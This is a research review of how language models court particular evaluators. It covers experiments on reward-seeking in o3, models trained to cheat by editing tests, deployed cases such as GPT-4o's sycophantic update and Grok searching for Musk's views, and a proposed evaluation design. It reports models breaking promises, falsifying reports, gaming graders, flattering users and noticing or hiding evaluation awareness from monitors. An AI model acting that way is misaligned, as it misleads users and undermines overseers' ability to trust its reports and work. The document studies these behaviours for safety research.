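The null result for agreement isn't strong evidence that such habits never generalise. The test changed both the kind of taste and the kind of question, so either change could have caused the failure, and the project used only one model. Behaviour spread more readily in the user-feedback study, where, for instance, a model trained on conversations about risky decisions also learned to lie about bookings. This may be because that model learned from rewards, or because films and philosophy differ more from the fruit examples than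 one harmful habit differs from another.

The fruit experiments are better evidence about a fixed loyalty than about ingratiation in the usual sense, and a stronger result would not have changed that. The model treated people well for sharing its assigned taste, whether or not their approval mattered. An ingratiating model would change its stated taste to match that of the person whose rating mattered. A developer could create a fixed loyalty deliberately or by accident.

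### Changing what a model believes about its judges

In the July 2026 study that included the promise-breaking experiment described earlier, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the reward without changing the reward itself. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model that writes clear code because users want it behaves the same as one that writes it because the grader rewards it, as long as users and the grader agree. To distinguish between these motives, the researchers made users and the grader disagree.

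They used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks around text. They then invented preferences for four authorities:

- the automated grader that scores code during OpenAI's training;
- users, meaning developers around the world who work with AI coding assistants;
- OpenAI's leadership;
- European Union law, which the researchers expected to matter little and included for comparison.

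As in the promise-breaking experiment, two copies of a model were trained on opposite preferences. The training data for each preference was about 4,600 invented documents, including company style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never an AI model obeying them, because the model being trained might simply have imitated that behavior.

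In early trials, the researchers described only one authority at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with EU law and adopted the style, so the change in its behaviour couldn't show which authority it was trying to please. When two authorities openly conflict, the model can't satisfy both, so its behaviour can show which one it favours.

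### From two percentages to a log-odds gap

Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, when the grader prefers them and users don't. Let R₂ be how often the second copy uses them, when users prefer them and the grader doesn't. The researchers compare the two rates with

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to follow users. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or that both influence it equally.

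The natural logarithm of the odds makes changes near 0% or 100% easier to compare with those in the middle. An increase of four percentage points multiplies the odds by more than five if the model starts at 1%, but by less than 1.2 if it starts at 50%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please one authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and then tested whether the method could identify which one. On short Python exercises, the gaps identified the right authority for all three models. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly, on average, when the two conflicted. The original model had favoured the grader more, so the method had detected the direction of the change but not which authority now had more influence. Comparing versions of a model is therefore safer than interpreting a single gap.

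### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, and then averaged the gaps over 14 coding tests.

The gap in favour of the grader over every other authority grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap was larger in the latest version than in the earliest.

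| Pair of authorities | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

The high probability for users and EU law means that the gap probably grew, though possibly only by a little. These probabilities account only for the uncertainty from the limited number of answers from each copy, and not for the possibility that retraining the copies would give somewhat different results. In a check with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, five retrained copies stayed within about six percentage points of one another, which suggests that the variation from retraining is modest.

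The results of individual tests were less consistent than the average. The grader's influence grew relative to all three rivals on short Python exercises and on the task that required breaking a promise. On a coding task combined with an ethical dilemma, its influence relative to users more likely fell than rose.

The promise-breaking results are more worrying than the coding-style results, because coding style is harmless. The late version's rates of 87% and 9% give a log-odds gap of about 4.2, so its odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times higher when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early version's rates of 40% and 24% give a gap of about 0.75, or roughly twice the odds. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

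Another possible explanation is that the late version remembered the documents better. All the versions could recall the grader's preference when asked directly, but later versions mentioned what they had learned more often while working on the coding tasks, and these mentions were almost always about the grader. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference, and the grader's influence still grew. On ten of the tests, though, this restriction left no more than 1.1% of the early version's answers, so the check is weaker than the main result.

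None of these versions had received safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, they are fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever appears to be scoring it, without making it more responsive to authority in general.

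### After training that rewards cheating

If the method measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat for a reward should score higher on it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models. Both were trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem.

Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style moved towards the grader's preference, averaged over the grader's three rivals. The average shift for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points before the training in cheating to 86 after it. When users were the rival, its shift rose from 29 to 83. The average for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15.

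The documents and style choices had nothing to do with editing tests, so the increase suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than a single behavior. The smaller effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less fully. It may also be smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less natural authorities for a Chinese model.

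### When a model recognises the test

Stating the authorities' preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but it can reveal to the model that it is being tested. When the researchers tried it, they detected some deference to the grader but couldn't reliably rank the models. The early version of o3 often appeared to follow the grader more than the late one did, the reverse of the result obtained with the documents.

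They think the main reason is that the late version reasoned more about what the test might be for. The late version was also worse at following instructions in general, which would by itself shrink the gap.

GPT-5.5, which had received safety training, gave especially unstable results. When the conflict was stated in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding one line that labelled the task a "subtle bug" changed these figures to −9 and −5. An auditor could have called the model deferential without that line and slightly defiant with it.

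The documents seem to avoid most of this problem. Automated graders scanned about 80,000 answers from models trained on the documents, and the researchers read the most suspicious ones. They found one answer in which a model wrote that the information about the grader might be misleading. But the scan could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and a more capable model might notice, but not mention, that somebody had altered its beliefs.

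This complicates any experiment on factions. Telling a model that conservatives will judge one answer and liberals another could easily look like a test of bias, and the model might respond with unusual care. Cues that appear as ordinary details about a person, like those in the user-feedback study, are less likely to reveal the experiment's purpose.

### Serving the reward or serving a faction

The three lines of research differ in who controlled the reward and in whether people with opposing interests took part.

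| Experiment | Who controlled the reward | Whom the model favoured | Conflict between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Each simulated user, for their own conversation | Gameable users received harmful encouragement | Two groups wanted different answers but never competed |
| Fruit preferences | Nobody, since the model copied examples | Users who shared its assigned taste | The groups differed in taste, but their approval had no effect |
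| Changed beliefs | A grader, according to the documents | The grader, increasingly as training went on | None, since users appeared as a single group |

The user-feedback study comes closest to showing favour towards a human faction, but the reward explains the favour. This is fairly clear because the researchers chose red arbitrarily to mark gameable users. If people who liked blue had rewarded harmful encouragement instead, the model would presumably have encouraged them. The study is evidence that the model learned to respond to cues, which requires no reasoning about whom to please.

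The work on changed beliefs is evidence for the more sophisticated possibility that a model acts on its idea of what its judge wants. Here the model favoured an automated process, and the people involved mostly lost out. The comparison between users and OpenAI's leadership comes closest to a contest between human groups, and the model's preference between them hardly changed during training. This would be expected if neither group seemed to control the score.

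Nobody has tested whether a model that follows whoever it believes controls the reward will side with progressives if it comes to believe that progressive raters control it. The two findings together suggest that it would, and each step is plausible. But a model might have a clear idea of "the grader" from thousands of scored programming tasks and only a vague idea of the people who rate its political answers. An audit could test this with the belief method, using documents about rival groups of raters instead of the grader and users.

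The fruit experiments also suggest that favour towards one group may not extend to subjects the training never covered. A model that learned to please conservative raters on gun control might treat them no differently from other raters on medical questions. Finding no favouritism on one subject would then be weak evidence about another.

None of these experiments forced the model to choose between groups judging the same answer. In the user-feedback study, it could please gameable users without displeasing the rest, because each person saw only their own conversation. A more direct experiment would have two groups with opposed views rate every answer but count only one group's ratings in the reward. The researchers would then train a second copy of the model with the other group's ratings. If each copy favoured the group whose ratings counted, the reward would be the cause. If both favoured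 the same group, the cause would more likely be a slant that predated the training.

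## Cases from deployed systems

Companies have documented a few products that pleased some of their evaluators and displeased others. These cases were not experiments, so identifying the cause depends largely on what each company chose to disclose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

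An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer scores two points more on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The flattering answer earns more reward once the share exceeds one third, even though both answers' scores on each signal stay the same. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

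Before the launch, the automated tests and the user trial generally looked good. The trial tracked ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model. The expert testers' doubts were mainly about tone and style. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI's review covered hundreds of signals, which may help explain why a vague feeling among a few testers had so little influence. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when user trials look good.

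Both the feedback data and the developer's choices seem to have contributed. Thumbs ratings probably rewarded agreeable answers, but OpenAI decided how much weight to give the ratings and then trusted the trial users over the testers. In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes or suggest that the model reasoned about whom to please.

It is also unclear whether the users who liked the update were a faction. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so some people may have liked a flattering answer at first and regretted it later. It also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. An average from the trial would not reveal a group that disliked the update from the start.

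### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Earlier that month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by the organisation LMArena. A model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

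However, the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not to the model people could download. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. LMArena then added the public version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop suggests the tuning helped a great deal with voters, but the two versions may have differed in more than style.

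In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its policies. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Meta had not explained that the result didn't apply to the public model.

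The evaluators were the site's visitors, who evidently liked the experimental version. The ranking's operators were unhappy, and developers who chose Maverick because of its rank had reason to be unhappy too. The immediate cause was Meta's decision to enter a version made to please voters. Votes from the site can also serve as preference data, but it isn't clear from these statements whether Meta trained that version on them.

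Meta could show voters one version of its model and give developers another, much as the manager Bar-Isaac and Deb describe can act differently toward each audience when the audiences observe him separately. Meta lost this advantage once people could compare the two versions.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer to which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote in its reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

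The behaviour was inconsistent. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments, despite the request for a one-word answer.

Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk, and it told the model to search for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison therefore guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, turned to Musk as the owner of the company that built it. xAI gave a similar explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on July 15. xAI said Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, but knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company".

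xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, as The Decoder (2025) reported, xAI had written in the system prompt that this deference was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. The second fix matters because an instruction can suppress a habit without removing its cause.

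According to xAI, the model inferred for itself whom to follow. Training may have encouraged that inference, but xAI had not published a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, when Fast Company Middle East covered the story. Musk had criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media", and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI changed the chatbot's instructions shortly before releasing Grok 4. Users then complained of a shift to the right. These reports don't connect that change in instructions with the searches for Musk's views.

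Musk counts as an evaluator because an owner can influence how a company trains and releases its models. But there is no evidence that he liked the behaviour, and his company publicly rejected it. Users who wanted an independent answer had more reason to object.

Grok's reasoning also doesn't prove that Musk's opinion decided the answer. To find out, xAI could have given Grok search results in which Musk took the opposite position. It could also have told Grok that somebody else owned the company. If Grok had then looked up the new owner's views, it would have been deferring to whoever was in charge, not to Musk in particular.

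### Models that speculate about their graders

Some models also reason about evaluators that nobody has mentioned to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model that speculated about a "grader" during training tasks. In one task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and didn't ask what the user meant. In a separate safety test, a version of the model without the usual safeguards faced two conflicting requirements and favoured the one it thought the grader could check.

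Anthropic was concerned because early versions of the model seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over succeeding. It found no clear examples of the finished model reasoning openly in this way. The finished model also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of grading by sampling tens of thousands of training episodes and using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. A classifier flagged attempts to exploit a grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts referred to grading. Anthropic doesn't consider the method reliable enough for precise estimates. The 5% figure may be too low because the researchers examined only 50 points in each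 episode.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that at the start of reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the prompts had not. In training tasks related to alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Yet in a large group of coding tasks, the model earned reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. How often a model writes about a grader is therefore a poor measure of how often it exploits one.

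The rate of written references to the grader also stayed fairly constant during training, whereas the grader's influence grew in the controlled experiment on OpenAI's o3. The two results are compatible because a model can mention a grader equally often while giving more weight to the grader's wishes.

An informal test of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, comes closer to showing unequal treatment of evaluators. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating, run with and without a line stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because the line suggested that someone was judging its conduct as well as its result, or because it took the line as a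 hint that shortcuts were not allowed. The comparison used a single task, and the researcher called the work very tentative.

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, an AI judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

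### Which conditions the cases meet

The table applies the four conditions for selective ingratiation to each case.

| Case | Answer changes with the judge | Change raises that judge's approval | Change is unwarranted | Others get no equal concession, or lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not shown | Yes, among trial users | Yes | Not shown |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Only because Meta supplied two versions | Yes, among Arena voters | Disputed | Partly, since the public got another version |
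| Grok 4 | Not shown | Unknown | Yes | Probably, since Grok sought out Musk's view |
| Early Opus 4.8 | Not tested | Unknown | In some tasks | Sometimes, when the user's wishes came second |
| Fable 5.2 test | Yes, in one task | Not measured | Yes, when it cheated | Unknown |

On the available evidence, GPT-4o fails the first condition because OpenAI gave everyone the same update. ChatGPT's memory of users is a possible exception, because OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If expert testers used new accounts, they might have received less flattery than long-standing users, but OpenAI didn't report such a comparison.

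Maverick comes closer to meeting the first condition, but Meta did the tailoring, and neither version had to work out who was judging it. Grok did infer whom to follow, but the reports don't show its answers changing with the judge. Its behaviour looks more like loyalty, which its developer said it didn't want.

The reports also provide little evidence of how common these behaviours are. Willison described four attempts at the one-word question, and Grok searched for Musk's views in three of them, but people are more likely to share a surprising answer than an ordinary one. If 10,000 people had tried similar questions and Grok had consulted Musk's views only 1% of the time, there would still have been about 100 examples to post. Anthropic's figures are proportions of a known total, but they describe training episodes, not conversations with customers.

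A case report also can't establish how the model would have behaved with other evaluators. OpenAI didn't describe training a second copy of GPT-4o on the expert testers' ratings, and xAI didn't report whether Grok would have deferred to a different owner.

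## Designing a human evaluation that would detect favouritism

A controlled experiment could compare the answers a model gives to rival evaluators and record what each side thinks of both sets of answers. No published study appears to do all of this, so the following design is a proposal that combines parts of several existing evaluations.

### Evaluations that use part of the design

The survey by Stray and colleagues already has people on both sides of an issue judge the same answers. Each participant read one randomly chosen answer on each of four issues and rated it on seven statements about approval. On every one of the 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so a model rarely has to displease one side to satisfy the other. The balanced answer was on the Pareto frontier for 85% of the issues, meaning no other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the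 other side less. But the models had no information about who would read their answers, so the survey measures what each side likes without testing whether a model tailors its answers to either side.

The larger study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall is a precedent for blind rating. Its participants compared anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Fu and colleagues instead varied the user's identity, but they measured only which way each answer leaned, not whether people approved of it.

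Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses pairs of requests, one for each side of a topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) explains that an AI judge compares the two answers, then rates how fully each one complies with the request and how much it hedges. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90–91% for even-handedness, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. These scores measure how evenly a model treats opposing positions, but not whether it favours some of the people asking. A model could help equally well with essays for and against gun control and still slant its answer when a gun owner asks a neutral question.

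The closest precedent for measuring what one group gains and another loses comes from election research. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, described a candidate for Congress to 2,500 Americans, varying his party and the group he promised to work for: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for him. Most Americans consider themselves middle class, so that version served as the broad appeal. The table, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, shows how support changed when he courted a narrower group instead.

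| Candidate and group courted | Change among members | Change among others |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, religious conservatives | +22.6 | −29.8 |
| Republican, Latinos | +17.5 | −22.2 |
| Republican, unions | −13.4 | −21.6 |
| Democrat, religious conservatives | −9.7 | −35.9 |
| Democrat, Latinos | 0.0 | −19.1 |
| Democrat, unions | +6.4 | −18.3 |

Outsiders disliked the narrower appeal in every case, but only the Republican who courted religious conservatives clearly gained among the group's members (defined as born-again Christians). The gain among Latinos could be due to chance, because the survey had only about 15 Hispanic respondents for each of the eight versions. The published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), concluded that the penalty from voters outside the group was enough to erase the benefits of targeting. A test of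 AI models should check whether an answer aimed at a faction actually pleases its members, and it should recruit enough members of each faction rather than rely on a general sample.

### The procedure

The proposed test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose two factions and a set of contested questions, and publish these choices and their planned analysis before they collect any answers.
2. They ask the model each question with a cue for faction A, with a cue for faction B and with no cue, several times each.
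3. They remove the prompts, along with any phrase in an answer that names the user's group, such as "as a fellow gun owner".
4. Members of both factions rate all the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which cue the model received.
5. Separate judges, who don't know the cue either, score each answer for accuracy and completeness.

With 30 questions, three cues and five answers per question for each cue, the panel would rate 450 answers. Both factions must rate all of them, but each person should see only one answer to any question, because someone who read all three versions could easily guess what the researchers had varied.

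The facts should favour A's position on some questions and B's on others. If they always favoured B, only pleasing A would require errors, so the model could look biased towards A because of the choice of questions. A few uncontroversial questions, such as how to remove a stain, would show whether the model treats the factions differently even when they don't disagree.

The cue should be a detail that leaves the question unchanged, such as a mention of volunteering for a local party. It also has to be equally informative for both factions. Suppose readers can identify A's members from their cue 95% of the time but B's members only 65%. A model that tried equally hard to please both factions would often fail to recognise B's members and would seem to favour A. Researchers can check the cues beforehand by asking people and a separate model to guess the user's faction from each one.

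### Tailoring, gain, favouritism and cost

Suppose the test produces these average ratings on the 7-point scale:

| Raters | Answers written for A | Answers written for nobody in particular | Answers written for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction A | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Faction B | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Tailoring is the average advantage of a faction's own answers over its rival's. A prefers its own by 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2 points and B by 5.2 − 4.0 = 1.2 points, so

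tailoring = (1.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.2

The gain is how much more a faction likes the answers written for it than the answers written without a cue. Favouritism is the difference between the two gains:

gain for A = 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8

gain for B = 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2

favouritism towards A = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The cost is how much less a faction likes the answers written for its rival than the answers written without a cue:

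cost to B when the model courts A = 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0

cost to A when the model courts B = 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4

Each faction prefers its own answers by the same 1.2 points, so the model seems even-handed if we look only at tailoring. We need the middle column to split each preference into a gain and a loss, and the split differs between the factions. For A, the gain is 0.8 and the loss is 0.4, so most of the preference comes from answers A likes. For B, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 1.0, so most of it comes from answers B dislikes.

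This measure captures what B's members think of answers they would not normally see. A low rating is evidence that they object to an answer, but it doesn't establish harm, since they may dislike an accurate answer. The separate judges therefore have to check how each answer describes the other side.

### Telling the patterns apart

The next table gives invented results for four kinds of model. Each cell of ratings covers answers for A, for nobody in particular and for B, in that order.

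| Pattern | A's ratings | B's ratings | What the separate judges find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flattery | 5.8, 5.0, 4.6 | 4.6, 5.0, 5.8 | Quality falls by a similar amount with either cue |
| Fixed slant towards A | 5.6, 5.6, 5.6 | 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 | Quality is the same with every cue |
| Legitimate adaptation | 5.8, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 | Quality is the same or better with a cue |
| Selective ingratiation | 5.8, 5.0, 4.6 | 4.0, 5.0, 5.2 | Quality falls when the cue points to A |

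Equal flattery produces as much tailoring as selective ingratiation, but no favouritism. The two factions also lose equally, though the answers could be unfair to both if each misstated the other side's views. With a fixed slant, all four measures are zero even though A is much happier than B. The slant shows only in the gap between the two factions' ratings, which could also arise because B rates more strictly.

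Legitimate adaptation can have a favouritism score of 0.6, the same as selective ingratiation. For example, if A consists of patients and B of physicians, a plainer explanation may help patients a great deal while physicians gain little from a more technical one. This case differs from ingratiation because the answers for A are no less accurate or complete. It also helps to find that physicians don't dislike the answers written for patients, but this isn't essential, since they may dislike a plain explanation that is entirely appropriate for patients.

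Researchers therefore need both the factions' ratings and the judges' scores to conclude that a model ingratiates itself selectively. The judges' scores would also show whether a model overpraises everybody equally, which the comparison between cues would not detect.

### Making the factions' ratings comparable

If B rates everything one point lower than A, the measures stay the same, because each is the difference between two ratings by the same faction. Rasch models of rater severity can similarly adjust for differences between individual raters. It is harder to correct for a faction that uses a narrower part of the scale. For example, B's members may avoid extreme scores, so that a large improvement raises their ratings by only a fraction of a point.

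Researchers can test for this by including sound and deliberately faulty answers on subjects that the factions don't dispute. If A rates the sound answers 2.0 points above the faulty ones and B rates them 1.0 point above, one point from B corresponds to two from A. On A's scale, B's gain becomes 0.4 instead of 0.2, and favouritism falls from 0.6 to 0.4. B's loss when the model courts A rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The correction can therefore make the model look fairer on one measure and less fair on another. It also assumes that both factions care equally about the faults in the test answers. If B minds those faults less, the correction exaggerates B's reactions to everything else, so researchers should report the results with and without it.

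The answers without a cue create another problem, because a model's default may already suit one side. Suppose that whenever the model has no cue, it writes as if for B:

| Raters | Answers written for A | Answers without a cue | Answers written for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction A | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Faction B | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A's gain is now 1.2 and B's is 0. The model appears to favour A strongly, although it gives answers that B likes in two of the three conditions. This is a realistic concern because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models seem to respond as if the asker leans left. One remedy is to add a fixed reference answer written jointly by members of both factions. If both factions rate it 5.0, the answers for A score 0.8 higher than it among A's raters, and the answers for B score 0.2 higher among B's raters, as in the original example. Researchers could also add a condition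 in which the user claims to be politically neutral.

### Cues that survive in the answers

Raters who don't see the prompt may still guess whom an answer was written for, because an answer written for conservatives may sound conservative. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies in which people used a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot to check news headlines. Most correctly perceived which way it leaned.

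Raters who notice which group an answer is aimed at may react to that instead of the content. The candidates who lost support among outsiders had named the group they would work for, and an answer that obviously addresses A might annoy B for the same reason. After the rating is finished, researchers should ask each rater to guess whether the model wrote the answer for A, for B or for nobody in particular. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. If raters are right much more often, researchers can check whether the loss in ratings is larger among those who guessed correctly.

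Perfect blinding is impossible because an answer's content can reveal which faction it was written for. If the model tells faction A that a policy A dislikes has failed, and tells faction B that the evidence is mixed, anyone who follows politics can guess which answer was for whom. Researchers could separate content from style by having an editor rewrite a sample of answers in one plain style without changing the claims. If measured favouritism falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after the rewriting, most of it came from tone and wording. This distinction matters because experts on sycophancy disagree most about whether warmth and tact count as sycophancy. The editor must not see the cues about faction, and someone else should check that the claims are unchanged.

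### Questions with no correct answer

Accuracy judges are of limited use on a question such as whether abortion should be legal, because an answer can mislead without any false statement if it leaves out one side's best argument. Before the test, members of both factions could agree on a list of the facts and arguments that a complete answer to each question should mention. The judges would then count how many each answer includes. If the average answer mentions eight out of ten without a cue, eight with B's cue and five with A's cue, the model is leaving out points for A that it includes for everyone else.

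Comparing the two tailored answers can also reveal a problem when nobody knows the truth. Suppose the model tells A that a higher minimum wage certainly destroys jobs, and tells B that it certainly doesn't. At least one answer is wrong or overconfident, and the judges don't have to decide which. This only works for factual claims and stated levels of confidence, since a model can recommend different charities to people with different values without contradicting itself.

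The judges should come from both factions and from neither, with their scores reported separately, since people's politics may influence what they consider complete. Some judges could also use *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a questionnaire that its developers validated for measuring perceived sycophancy. This would supply the evidence of human perception that *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* found missing. The same review warns that tests in which users describe themselves may confuse sycophancy with personalisation. The accuracy scores and the agreed lists reduce that risk, but some answers will remain open to dispute, and the researchers should count these separately from both.

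### Deciding the analysis in advance

A test of six models on 20 questions offers 120 chances to find favouritism. If none of the models had any, and the researchers used the usual 5% threshold for each comparison, they would still expect about six positive results. The chance of at least one, assuming the comparisons are independent, would be

1 − 0.95^120 = 99.8%

The simplest protection is to name one main measure in advance, such as each model's average favouritism over all the questions. Researchers can still look for favouritism on individual questions, but should confirm anything they find with new questions and new raters. Favouritism combines four averages, so it is less precise than any one of them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, estimating favouritism with a margin of error of 0.3 points takes about 400 independent ratings for each average. Repeated ratings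 from the same person add less precision than independent ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an example of this discipline. The OpenAI team wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They registered three hypotheses and froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes they had set aside. One hypothesis was that their predictions would beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model, and they reported that the data did not support it. They also disclosed that the predictions included a change to their method made after GPT-5.4's release. Without a registered plan, they could easily have presented only the comparisons that had gone well.

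### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested for political bias may answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

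Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably identify the runs in which it noticed. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

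A better approach is to make the test resemble ordinary use. For the OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They compared these replayed conversations with real ones and with traditional tests. They used GPT-5.2 both to write the replies and to look for signs that the model had recognised a test.

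| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | At least 98.9% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed and real conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. The copy of the model seems to have recognised traditional tests largely by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

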